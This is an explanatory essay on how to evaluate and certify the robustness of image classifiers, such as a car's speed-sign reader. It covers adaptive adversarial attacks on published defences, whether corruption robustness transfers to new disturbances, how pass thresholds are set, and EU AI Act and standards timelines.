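Athalye, Carlini and Wagner tried these techniques on nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. The paper for each defence claimed, without a formal proof, that it could withstand an attacker with full access. Seven of the defences relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. The other two used forms of adversarial training, and the claims about them held.

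Researchers responded by testing their defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed with full knowledge of the defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) then examined 13 defences from major conferences, nearly all of which had faced an adaptive attack by their own developers. All 13 were much weaker than claimed, and the developers of 12 replied and confirmed the findings. Tramèr and colleagues did not choose the defences by whether their attacks succeeded, but they did choose them to illustrate different ideas, so 13 out of 13 is not a failure rate for defences in general.

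Four cases from the two studies show how the original tests went wrong:

| Defence | Accuracy under the developers' attack | Under a better attack | Problem with the first attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, which turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros | 80% | 30% | it searched the encoded values poorly |
| Random resizing and padding of the image | 32.8% | 0.0% | it prepared for a few fixed random choices |
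| k-Winners-Take-All, which keeps only the largest values in each layer | 50.0% | 0.16% | it followed slopes that held only over tiny distances |
| A classifier with one detector per label to reject attacked images | 30% | 11% | it spent effort on detectors it didn't need to fool |

In the original tests of thermometer encoding, images computed on a different network reduced accuracy to 67%, a larger drop than the attack with full access caused. This was a warning sign, because an attacker with full access should do at least as well as one without it. The final accuracy of 30% was also below the 47% that adversarial training achieved on its own, so adding thermometer encoding had made the network weaker.

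k-Winners-Take-All's developers had run their attacks for only 20 to 40 steps. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random shifts of the image at each step, which smoothed out the jumps. In the last case, they had expected the defence to hold because its design was simple and its developers had tested it carefully.

Croce and Hein reached a similar result without adapting their attacks to each network. They ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic networks and measured lower robust accuracy than published for all but one. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight. For the exception, the two figures differed by 0.03 points, and its developers had used PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps each. AutoAttack also gave lower accuracy than all nine published results for networks with random components, by more than 10 points in seven cases.

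Defences are apparently still being proposed and then broken. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes this cycle in a short review of a decade of defences, with adversarial training among the few methods that hold up in tests. It concludes that no defence for systems that handle both images and text yet combines practical robustness, provable guarantees and scalability. The review does not test defences with new attacks, so it provides little evidence of how often recent ones fail.

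### Checks on the attack

A tester can learn a lot about an attack by changing its settings and seeing how its success rate changes. The checks below come mainly from Carlini et al. and Athalye et al.

| Check | Expected result | What a different result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Double the number of steps | the success rate hardly changes | the attack stopped too early |
| Add random restarts | the success rate hardly changes | the outcome depends on the starting point, and more failures probably remain |
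| Compare many small steps with one large step | many small steps do at least as well | the search gets stuck |
| Increase the budget gradually | success rises | the gradients don't lead towards failures |
| Remove the budget | success reaches 100% | the attack or its code is faulty |
| Run an attack without gradients | it finds almost nothing that the gradient attack missed | gradient masking |
| Try 10,000 random changes per image | they find almost nothing that the attack missed | the attack misses even common failures |
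| Attack a network known to be fragile | the attack succeeds | there is a bug in the attack |
| Adapt the attack to the defence | it beats every standard attack | the adaptation has the wrong target |

The check without a budget works because an unlimited attack should always succeed. An attacker with no limit can replace a photograph of a 30 sign with one of an 80 sign, so if the attack fails on some photographs, the search has missed a change that works. Even a budget of half the brightness range is enough to turn every image the same mid-grey. The network then gives them all the same label, so with ten equally common labels it can be right at most a tenth of the time. Tramèr and colleagues found one paper whose attacks on handwritten digits had that budget but didn't bring accuracy down to zero, and they took this as a sign that the attacks were too weak.

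When comparing a gradient attack with a gradient-free one, the tester should compare results on individual images as well as totals. Suppose the gradient attack breaks 100 of 1,000 images and the gradient-free attack breaks 60. If the gradient attack missed 25 of those 60, its search failed on at least those 25 images, even though it breaks more overall. Together the two attacks break 125 images.

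Bugs in attack code are common enough to check for separately. In one of the 13 defences, the developers' version of PGD left out the step that keeps only the sign of the gradient, so the attack barely changed images that the network classified confidently. It succeeded 8.5% of the time with the usual loss and over 32% with a loss based on raw outputs. These two figures normally differ by a few percentage points at most, so the gap led Tramèr and colleagues to read the code.

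Adapting an attack takes the most skill, because the tester has to work out which part of the system stops the standard attack and then design a search that overcomes it. One defence rejected any image whose raw outputs behaved unusually when the system added noise, and its developers claimed to detect 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues took an ordinary image with a different label and altered the attack image to reproduce the ordinary image's raw outputs. The version of the defence with a single source of noise then detected only 17% of the attacks. When they also averaged over the noise, it detected none. To fool a sign reader with such a detector, an attacker would alter a 30 sign so that it produced the same outputs as an ordinary photograph of an 80 sign.

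Passing every check doesn't prove that the attack was strong. Carlini and colleagues call their list neither necessary nor sufficient, and expect that some completely ineffective defences would satisfy all of it. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object that researchers had begun to treat five of these warning signs as a conclusive test, although gradient masking can occur without them. In the formula above, the checks raise d by an unknown amount.

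### Should a standard prescribe fixed attacks?

AutoAttack's fixed settings suit a certification body that has hundreds of networks to assess and can't invent a new attack for each one. Croce and Hein add that even researchers who tried to follow the guidelines of Carlini and colleagues sometimes evaluated their defences badly. Two laboratories that run the same suite on the same network should get almost the same figure, while two teams of skilled attackers may not. Wang and colleagues also want standardised procedures, so that people can compare networks fairly.

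Tramèr and colleagues argue that for any given attack, someone can build a fragile network that stops it. In the one-dimensional example, rounding the outputs is enough to disable any attack that relies only on the exact gradient. They conclude that no automated tool can replace adapting attacks by hand. AutoAttack had been tried on four of the 13 defences they studied, and on two of those it only partly succeeded, while their own attacks broke the defence completely. AutoAttack also can't be used directly on many systems that reject suspicious inputs.

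Developers can tune a model to a fixed suite of attacks without intending to cheat. A team that trains 20 versions of a sign reader and keeps the one with the best AutoAttack score selects partly for robustness and partly for properties that make AutoAttack less effective. The RobustBench leaders' AutoAttack scores are roughly 2 points above their lowest known scores. That gap is small for a ranking, but it is twice the carmaker's allowance.

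The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Croce and Hein propose AutoAttack only as a minimum, and Tramèr and colleagues keep standard attacks as a sanity check. A standard could use a fixed suite of attacks to reject networks but not to certify them. A rejection would be valid even if the developer had tuned the network to the suite, since any image the network misclassifies is still a failure. If a network passed, a team that didn't build it would then try an adaptive attack. Another team might not find the same failures, but anyone could verify the ones that the first team found.

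The suite would also need updating, but a published standard changes slowly. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) offers one way to update it, with a program that assembles a suite from AutoAttack's components rather than having someone choose the combination by hand. A standard could refer to a separate list of attacks that a committee revises more often than the standard itself.

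The draft of Part 3 requires none of these checks, but it does require an organisation to document and justify any algorithm that generates or transforms its test data, which would presumably include an attack. A reader of the carmaker's documents might therefore learn which attack the carmaker used, but not whether it was strong enough. ISO/IEC could largely fix this by asking for results from a run with twice as many steps and from at least one gradient-free attack.

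### How to word a negative result

"The sign reader is robust to adversarial attacks" claims too much, and nobody could test it without knowing which attacks it means. Athalye and colleagues recommend a claim that gives the accuracy, the distance measure, the budget and the attacker's knowledge, so that another team can try to refute it. For the carmaker's 4 failures in 1,000, a fair statement would be:

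> The attacks listed below had full access to the network and could change each colour value by up to 2/255. They caused misreadings on 4 of 1,000 randomly drawn photographs of signs. With 95% confidence, the same attacks would cause misreadings on at most 0.91% of such photographs. Stronger attacks may cause more, and this test sets no upper limit for them.

The third sentence is easy to misread because its confidence bound accounts for chance in which photographs were sampled, but not for attacks that miss failures. Suppose 30% of signs have a failure within the budget, and the attacks find it on only one in 75 of those signs. They will then succeed on about 0.4% of all signs. Testing 100,000 photographs would bring the bound close to 0.4%, but the attacks would still miss the failures on the other 29.6% of signs.

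After this statement, the carmaker should list each attack with its steps and restarts, the result of every check, the parts of the system that the attack had to get around, and who ran it. The carmaker should also give a good reason for any limit on computing time because, as Athalye and colleagues point out, a network doesn't become more robust when an attack takes ten seconds instead of one. Other teams also need access to the network itself so they can look for further failures. A carmaker that won't publish the weights could give them to an independent laboratory.

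The carmaker can also explain why it doubts that a better attack would find many more failures. Tramèr and colleagues did this for the classifier with one detector per label, after their attack had reduced its accuracy to 11%. They saw no reason to suspect masking in the design, their attack was simple enough to rule out many errors, and running it for 200 steps with 10 restarts lowered the accuracy by only one more point. They still described the evaluation as empirical. The carmaker's report also needs a date, because a later attack on the same photographs can only add to the 4 known failures.

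## Does robustness to tested disturbances carry over to untested ones?

Suppose the sign reader has met the 1% limit in fog, motion blur and sensor noise, and has withstood several attacks, but nobody has tested it with a low sun shining into the lens. The carmaker can extend its results to glare only if robustness transfers, meaning that a network robust to some disturbances is also robust to others.

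Optimists expect robustness to carry over to untested disturbances. To read signs through 15 different disturbances, a network presumably has to rely on the shapes of the digits, which should also help it with a sixteenth. Sceptics suspect that the network learns each disturbance separately and so may not cope with a new one. Both groups expect good results on familiar disturbances, so deciding between them requires tests on unfamiliar ones.

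### New corruptions unlike the old ones

Developers who follow the rules of ImageNet-C don't train on its 15 synthetic corruptions, but they do train on other altered images, a technique called data augmentation. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, suspected that some of these alterations resemble the test corruptions closely enough to prepare a model for them. For instance, overlaying shifted copies of a picture produces an image that looks much like motion blur.

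To measure the resemblance, they used the last hidden layer of an ordinary network, which turns each image into a list of numbers. Let f(t) be the average change in that list when someone applies alteration t to a set of images. The distance between a training scheme A and a corruption c is then

d(A, c) = the smallest ‖f(a) − f(c)‖ for any sampled alteration a in A

with f(c) averaged over many samples of the corruption. The formula takes the smallest distance because a few similar training images are enough. In one experiment with a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, the failure rate on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it.

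Mintun and colleagues tried 512 combinations of nine simple alterations as training schemes on CIFAR-10. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between a scheme's distance from the corruption and its failure rate was above 0.6, so schemes closer to a corruption usually produced fewer failures on it. Brightness was an exception.

They then built 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least like those of ImageNet-C, with severities that made both sets about equally hard for an ordinarily trained network. These are the failure rates of ResNet-50:

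| Training | ImageNet-C | New corruptions | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on new corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | | |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 points | 2.0 points |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 points | 5.3 points |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 points | 1.1 points |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 points | 9.4 points |

AugMix, which blends several altered copies of an image, and Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches, performed almost equally well on ImageNet-C. On the new corruptions, AugMix kept about 60% of its gain and Patch Gaussian about 13%. The new set isn't simply harder, because five other networks, whose robustness doesn't come mainly from augmentation, did no worse on it overall.

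The sizes of these gains depend heavily on the choice of corruptions. If two of the ten corruptions had been left out, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have done no better than ordinary training. The new corruptions, which include sparkles and checkerboards, are also synthetic, so a carmaker can't use the experiment to determine how much of a gain would remain on the road.

### From altered images to real photographs

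Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet networks under 213 conditions, including synthetic corruptions, PGD attacks and seven collections of unaltered photographs and video frames. More accurate networks tend to do better everywhere, and the study removes that effect. If acc₁ is a network's accuracy on the standard test and acc₂ its accuracy on the changed one, its effective robustness is

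ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁)

where β(acc₁) is the accuracy on the changed test that is typical of ordinary networks with the same acc₁. Suppose networks that score 76% on the standard test usually score 63% on the other. One that scores 76% and 65% has an effective robustness of 2 points.

The main comparison used the ImageNet retest. Among networks with special training or extra data, effective robustness to corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on the retest photographs, so one accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other. The correlation for attacks was −0.05. Training on far more data helped some networks, but at best it reduced the drop in accuracy on the retest from 8.6 to 7.5 points.

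This is strong evidence against treating an average over corruptions as a measure of general robustness. It is weaker evidence about robustness to weather, because the retest photographs differ from the originals mainly in how people selected them, and a network that handles fog well has no obvious advantage on them. Taori and colleagues also found some transfer to other test sets. DeepAugment with AugMix had an effective robustness of 11.2 points on paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects. Adversarially trained networks averaged 6.7 points on one set of video frames, although they classified fewer of the changed frames correctly than comparable ordinary networks.

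The study closest to the carmaker's problem is more encouraging. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested networks that label every part of a street scene. They compared results on the 15 synthetic corruptions at severity 3 with results on ACDC, the collection of real street images in bad weather and darkness. Across networks, the correlation between the two averages was 0.759. For single conditions it varied widely:

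| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | night | 0.270 |

Synthetic frost predicted the networks' ranking in real fog better than synthetic fog did, so a corruption's name is a poor guide to which real conditions it predicts. Agnihotri and colleagues didn't subtract the effect of ordinary accuracy, so part of the 0.759 correlation may only reflect that generally more accurate networks do better in any weather. This effect doesn't matter to a carmaker choosing between two networks, but a correlation can't confirm that either network meets the 1% limit in real snow.

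Mintun and colleagues suggest that gains carry over to a real disturbance if it resembles the synthetic one, and that this could explain why studies of real photographs reach different conclusions. They didn't test this on real images.

### Noise, fog and attacks

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019) conclude in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* that training against attacks, the hardest test, does not ensure robustness to other disturbances. They trained ResNet-18 networks to sort photographs into birds, dogs, insects, primates and fish, and scored robustness as accuracy on altered images divided by accuracy on clean ones. Training on PGD attacks left the average score for ten common disturbances unchanged at 0.85. Training on those ten disturbances raised that average to 0.97, but raised the score under a PGD attack with full access to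 the network only from 0.00 to 0.01.

That second result averages large changes that cancel out, so "independent" is the wrong word for it. Training on PGD attacks raised the score for noise from 0.81 to 0.95 and for blur from 0.78 to 0.94, but lowered it for contrast from 0.87 to 0.75. The score is also a ratio, so it doesn't show whether accuracy on clean images fell.

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, found the same pattern on CIFAR-10 with a larger network. The table gives accuracy, averaged over five severities, and the mean corruption error (mCE) relative to the ordinarily trained network:

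| Training | Shot noise | Fog | Contrast | Average of 15 corruptions | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68% | 90% | 82% | 77% | 100% |
| With Gaussian noise | 92% | 72% | 57% | 83% | 98% |
| Adversarial | 83% | 73% | 77% | 81% | 108% |
| AutoAugment | 78% | 95% | 95% | 86% | 64% |

Yin and colleagues explain this by treating a picture as a sum of wave patterns, in which low frequencies form broad areas of light and dark and high frequencies form fine grain. Pixel noise contains a lot of high-frequency change compared with natural images, while fog and loss of contrast mostly alter the low frequencies. A network trained on noise or attacks learns to ignore fine grain and relies more on the broad areas, which fog changes. When they added noise at only the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network failed less than half as often as the networks trained on noise or attacks.

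Training on noise with the same frequencies as fog reduced accuracy in the densest fog from 74% to 46%, so frequency is not the whole explanation. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) report in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* that the frequencies a network is sensitive to depend on its dataset, training method and architecture. The carmaker would therefore have to measure these frequencies for its own sign reader.

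Robustness carries over more dependably between random noise and attacks that stay within the same small distance of an image. In a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, adversarial training usually helped with both, but training aimed at random noise gave up some robustness to attacks. A hybrid method combined their advantages but took longer to train. These results don't cover fog or glare, which change an image far more than the benchmark's small perturbations.

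Even robustness to one kind of attack can be a poor guide to robustness to another. *Auto-ART* (2026) compared the robust accuracy of ten RobustBench networks under the ℓ∞ distance with their robust accuracy under several distance measures. The average over the measures was 12.3 points lower than the ℓ∞ result, and the worst measure was 23.5 points lower. Networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks were consistently least robust under ℓ₁, which limits the total size of all changes. The size of these gaps depends on the budgets chosen, since no ℓ₁ budget is exactly as strict as a given ℓ∞ budget.

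### Withheld disturbances

The carmaker can test whether robustness carries over by keeping some disturbances out of training and then testing the final network on them. ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 allows for this, but it lists noisy data that the initial training did not take into account as only one of the options for test data.

A withheld disturbance is informative only if the training data contains nothing like it. Yin and colleagues trained networks on all the corruptions but one and tested them on the one left out. Accuracy on shot noise rose from 68% to 93%, but the training images still contained other kinds of noise. Accuracy in fog rose only from 90.0% to 90.6%. Laugros and colleagues had only one kind of pixel noise in their set. When they left it out, the score for noise rose from 0.81 to 0.83, which could be chance.

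Published tests often use disturbances that are the same as, or too similar to, those the network was prepared for. *BIRD* (2025) trains networks on 15 corruptions and tests for transfer on four others, including speckle noise and Gaussian blur. Laugros and colleagues found that a network trained on Gaussian noise alone kept 98% of its accuracy under speckle noise, so success on speckle noise is weak evidence of general robustness. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) studies noise inside the network, shaped to match particular changes to the image. By default, the test uses the same type and strength of change that shaped the noise, so those results concern known disturbances.

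Training on web images makes it even harder to withhold a disturbance, because *LAION-C* points out that these images already include blur and compression. A carmaker that controls its own data can withhold a whole family of disturbances from training, such as everything that scatters light in the lens, and give the test images to an independent laboratory. Once engineers have used the results to improve the network, they need a new family for the next test.

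The small number of families also limits the conclusion, however many photographs each contains. Mintun and colleagues compare corruptions to the examples in a dataset, and 15 examples make a very small dataset. If a network passed on 15 families drawn at random from all the disturbances that cars meet, the binomial formula would let us conclude with 95% confidence only that it fails on at most 18% of families. Lowering that bound to 1% would require it to pass on 299 families. In practice, nobody has a complete list of families to sample from, and related families provide less evidence than independent ones.

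### Why one robustness score is not enough

In Yin and colleagues' table, adversarial training makes the network more robust by one score and less robust by another, though both come from the same test. Average accuracy rises from 77% to 81%, but the mean corruption error (mCE) worsens from 100% to 108%. The mCE measures error relative to the ordinary network, so a rise in fog error from 10% to 27% counts as 2.7 times the baseline and outweighs larger absolute improvements on noise. Both formulas are valid, so a developer could choose whichever favours its network.

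The ranking of networks can also change with severity, as *CNS-Bench* (2025) found at seven levels of the contrast corruption.

Besides the full table of families and severities, the carmaker should therefore publish which families it withheld and how the network performed against attacks under each distance measure. Standards writers already have a basis for this. Wang and colleagues cite a German specification, DIN SPEC 92001-2, that treats resistance to attacks and resistance to corrupted data as two types of robustness. In TR 24029-1, ISO/IEC describe the available methods as partial indicators "whose conjunction enables robustness assessment". Considering the results together without averaging them prevents a good result in noise from making up for a bad one in fog. ISO/IEC were writing about different methods, but the evidence supports the same caution when a single method is used to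 test two disturbances.

### An experiment that could settle the question

No study so far combines real disturbances, disturbance families withheld from training, and networks that differ only in their training. A group of carmakers could run one by agreeing on, say, 30 disturbances that cameras meet on the road, including glare, mud and flickering signs, and photographing about 1,000 signs under each. They would then train 200 copies of one sign-reading network, each on synthetic versions of a different random half of the list, and test every copy on real photographs of all 30.

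Random assignment would separate the effect of training from the effect of design differences, which Taori and colleagues could only adjust for statistically. Before testing the copies on the withheld disturbances, the group would record its predictions, based on each copy's other results and a similarity measure like that of Mintun and colleagues.

If copies that met the 1% limit on their own half of the disturbances nearly always met it on the other half, the optimists would be right about sign readers. If copies met the limit less often on disturbances that were less similar to their own half, the group could estimate how similar a new disturbance has to be before a carmaker may rely on old results. The answer would apply only to this kind of network and these 30 disturbances, and would not cover an attacker who looks for a disturbance that isn't on the list.

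## Who sets the pass mark?

The carmaker alone chose the 1% limit for the sign reader. A rival could choose 5%, write down its reasons and also call its network robust under the draft of Part 3. Defenders of open thresholds think a standard that covers every use of neural networks has to allow this. Critics reply that a test proves little if the company being tested chooses the pass mark.

### Why a committee might leave the number open

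The acceptable failure rate depends on how much harm a failure does. Tamponi and colleagues compare a video filter for children with a shoplifting detector. The filter should block some harmless videos rather than let a harmful one through, while the detector's owner may put up with false alarms as long as it catches most thieves. Under a single limit on the overall failure rate, false alarms and misses would count equally in both systems.

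A percentage also means little unless the test is specified. A limit of 1% failures in fog may be easy to meet at a visibility of 600 metres and impossible at 30. A committee that set the percentage would have to specify the density of the fog too, and then set limits and test conditions for systems that use microphones, X-ray machines or bank records. Pass marks also go out of date, as the steep fall in error scores on ImageNet-C shows.

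The draft of Part 3 therefore leaves the choice to the organisation, which must base its threshold on the task, the context and good practice. Under the "Inception" clause, it must define thresholds at the start and justify them in its documentation. If engineers discover new risks during development, they must set and justify thresholds for those too. The people who know most about the product make the decision, and an auditor can read their reasons.

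This procedure still lets an organisation set a pass mark that its network already meets. An organisation that sets no threshold at the start has to define one during development, "considering a baseline performance evaluation", and that baseline could be the network's own early results. A team that measures a 2.6% failure rate in fog could set the threshold at 3%, run the formal assessment a month later and pass. It would have fixed the threshold before the assessment, as the draft requires, but after learning roughly what the result would be.

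### Two passes that nobody can compare

Tamponi and colleagues show how far apart two reasonable tests can be. They compare two published studies of networks that detect disease in medical images:

| | Kidney cancer in tissue slides | Signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | deliberate manipulation | a different patient population |
| Test | six attacks, each at three strengths | training on images from Shenzhen, testing on images from the United States |
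| Score | AUROC before and after, and attack success rate | AUROC before and after |

AUROC is the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Both teams could report that it fell by 0.02, but the figures wouldn't be comparable, because the first team tested attacks and the second tested performance on American patients. Each test may suit its purpose, which is why Tamponi and colleagues want standards to take account of context. But a hospital that sees only the word "robust" on both products can't tell which threat each developer tested.

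The problem also arises when buyers compare two products for the same job. Suppose one carmaker tests its sign reader at a visibility of 300 metres, where the limit is a 1% failure rate, and measures 0.6%. Another tests at 50 metres, where the limit is 5%, and measures 4%. Both pass, and the first certificate looks better. But if the first network fails on 12% of signs at 50 metres, a buyer who relied on the certificate has chosen the worse network for dense fog.

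Tamponi and colleagues propose standards in layers. General standards would set out terms, principles and the minimum evidence. Standards for each field would list the relevant disturbances, their causes and their remedies, depending on the use, the data and the type of model. A repository run by the European standards bodies would link these disturbances to recommended tests and benchmarks, with their known limits. Developers could propose new methods for the repository without waiting years for a revised standard.

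This would stop the first carmaker from choosing thin fog without explanation. It would not necessarily settle the percentage, because the repository would only provide information, and developers would still choose from a range of options. It would also require many new standards from bodies that have struggled to finish the general ones. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre prefers a small number of general requirements that are still "sufficiently prescriptive and clear". Tamponi and colleagues doubt that one document can be both general and prescriptive.

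### What Article 15 demands

In Europe the dispute has legal consequences. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life cycle. These systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and developers of systems that keep learning must limit feedback loops that could bias the results. The article sets no metric or threshold, but it has the Commission encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Under Article 13, the instructions for use must state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity against which the developer tested the system, so customers will get figures, but these may not be comparable between systems.

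Lawyers and engineers also use the word "robustness" differently. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) aims to bridge this gap. Article 15 of the Act covers adversarial examples under cybersecurity, whereas SC 42 treats resistance to them as a form of robustness. A developer that tests only for robustness in the Act's sense could therefore leave out attacks, which it would have to cover under cybersecurity.

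According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), in a version updated in October 2026, the duties for high-risk systems start on two dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, credit and policing;
- 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, listed in Annex I.

These dates are sixteen and twelve months later than first planned. Lawmakers postponed them in 2026, partly because the technical standards weren't ready.

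Article 15 does not necessarily bind the sign reader. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* reports that the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 count lane assistance in vehicles as a safety component. But the Act, as adopted in 2024, leaves most requirements for cars to vehicle approval law. The Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under that law.

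### What a harmonised standard does

A harmonised standard is one that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal, a system that conforms to it is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. An authority can challenge this presumption if it has evidence against it. Using the standard is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't use it must show in some other way that its system's level of robustness is "appropriate".

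An open threshold matters more in a harmonised standard, because a developer that chose its own pass mark and met it would be presumed to comply with the law. Tamponi and colleagues mention a checklist for assessing such standards, which requires the mandatory parts to leave no room for arbitrary choices. A standard with thresholds as open as those in the draft of Part 3 might have trouble meeting that criterion. Publishing Part 3 as an international standard would not be enough to create the presumption, since Europe would first have to adopt and cite it.

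### Where the European robustness standard went

The European committee for AI standards, JTC 21, first planned a single "AI trustworthiness framework". StandICT.eu's call for experts, *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements to the CEN/CLC JTC 21*, lists the five items of the Commission's request that it was meant to address: logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. The committee then split the framework into two parts. Part 1 covers the first three subjects, according to ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229:2025* (2025), a record at Serbia's standards institute. Part 2, known as prEN 18229-2, covers accuracy and robustness, and DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* dates the project to May 2025. ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-2:2025* (2025) reports that comments on an early version of Part 2 closed on 6 January 2026.

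During 2026 the committee divided the work again:

| Part | Earlier subject | Subject in late 2026 | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | logging, transparency, human oversight | logging | public enquiry began on 28 May 2026 |
| 2 | accuracy and robustness | transparency | draft dated January 2027 |
| 4 | none | accuracy | project began on 4 August 2026, no draft listed |
| 5 | none | robustness | project began on 4 August 2026, no draft listed |

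Part 3 presumably covers human oversight. StandICT.eu gives Part 2 the title "Transparency". In November 2026, DIN still called it "Accuracy and robustness", but the abstract was about transparency, so the draft probably doesn't contain robustness tests. StandICT.eu describes Part 4 as covering only accuracy, and DIN gives it the same start date as Part 5.

Robustness therefore now belongs to Part 5, planned as EN 18229-5. DIN lists neither a draft nor an abstract for it. Without a public text, developers have no European numbers or test methods to apply.

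The timetable for Part 1 suggests how long this could last. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* shows a year between the start of its enquiry and its planned publication at the end of May 2027. At that pace, Part 5 would have to enter its enquiry by early December 2026 to appear before the first high-risk duties begin a year later. It could more easily be ready for August 2028. According to the European Parliament, by October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management.

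Standards work on attacks is further along, and a separate draft on cybersecurity entered its enquiry in May 2026. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* lists adversarial examples among the threats it addresses, and StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* quotes a promise of "objective criteria" for decisions about technical solutions. It is unclear whether those criteria include a perturbation budget or a minimum attack strength.

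### Spain's advice in the meantime

Spain's supervisory agency AESIA wrote its non-binding robustness guide for this interval and plans to update it as the standards develop. (The version of December 2025 names the old Part 2 as the future basis for assessing robustness, so that reference is already out of date.)

The guide starts from the risks of the particular system. It has developers decide which property matters most, such as whether the output stays the same or varies only within a set range, and document the metrics, the thresholds and how to interpret them. If the developer can't guarantee enough robustness in some situation, the system should be able to stop in a controlled way. Testing begins with small changes to individual examples in the verification data, then extends to the validation data.

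Some thresholds can come from outside AI. In AESIA's example of an insulin pump, the dose has to stay within the manufacturer's recommended limits. An engineer can use those limits to set the largest permitted change in the network's output without having to decide what makes a network robust.

Its other example, the detector of false reports, needs more than one threshold. AESIA considers it especially serious if the system classes a genuine complaint as false, because the police may then not deal with it properly. Suppose a tester changes a few words in 1,000 genuine and 1,000 false reports, and 40 answers change, or 2% overall. If 36 of those are genuine reports that the system now calls false, 3.6% of real complainants are affected. A developer could set a limit of 1% for genuine reports that switch to false and 5% for false reports that switch to genuine. The carmaker should also set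 separate limits, since reading an 80 as a 30 causes annoyance and perhaps a rear-end collision, while reading a 30 as an 80 can make a car speed past a school.

### How aviation and road vehicles get their numbers

Aviation authorities do fix numbers. In its guidance on system safety for large aeroplanes, AMC 25.1309, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency explains where the best-known one comes from. Historically, there was about one serious accident per million flight hours, and systems caused about a tenth of them. That gives one in 10 million hours for all systems together. The authorities then assumed that an aeroplane has about 100 possible system failures that would be catastrophic, and divided again:

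10⁻⁶ · 1/10 · 1/100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The guidance states that the figure of 100 is arbitrary. It is still useful because every manufacturer works to the same figure and an assessor can trace each step.

This sector has the strictest target, but its authorities don't use it as a pass mark for software tests, because demonstrating that rate by testing is infeasible. Instead, they use the severity of a failure to decide how rigorously a team must specify, review and verify its code.

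Road vehicle standards leave more to the manufacturer. ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a broken chip, and grades each hazard by its severity, how often drivers are exposed to it and how well they can control it. For the highest grade, the usual target for random hardware failures is fewer than one failure per 100 million hours. ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise without a fault, such as when a working sign reader misreads a snowy sign. It has the manufacturer define what risk is acceptable and derive from that how much testing is enough, without prescribing one number for all functions.

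European law is more specific about systems that read speed limits. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) sets tests and technical requirements for intelligent speed assistance, the system in new cars that warns drivers who exceed the limit. Under recital 8, reproduced by Lexaris, the tests should ensure that a system "does not exceed the capability of an average human driver" in interpreting speed limits. The system only assists, so lawmakers didn't want to demand the abilities of a self-driving car. The regulation also gives road authorities a role, encouraging member states to place signs correctly and mark clearly where each speed zone starts and ends (Official Journal of the European Union, 2021).

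### From injuries to images

A similar derivation for the sign reader starts with the number of injuries that misread signs may cause. Let B be that number per mile. If p is the share of signs that the system misreads, then

B = s · p · h · u · a, so p = B / (s · h · u · a)

The other symbols stand for the steps between a wrong reading and an injury. Apart from the overall injury rate, which comes from the RAND study of test driving, the values here are invented:

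| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| B | tolerable injuries from misread signs | 1% of the human rate of 77 per 100 million miles |
| s | signs per mile | 2 |
| h | share of misreadings that give too high a limit | 20% |
| u | chance that the driver follows the wrong limit | 10% |
| a | chance that this causes a reported injury | 1 in 10,000 |

B is then 7.7 × 10⁻⁹ per mile, and

p = 7.7 × 10⁻⁹ / (2 · 0.2 · 0.1 · 0.0001) ≈ 0.0019

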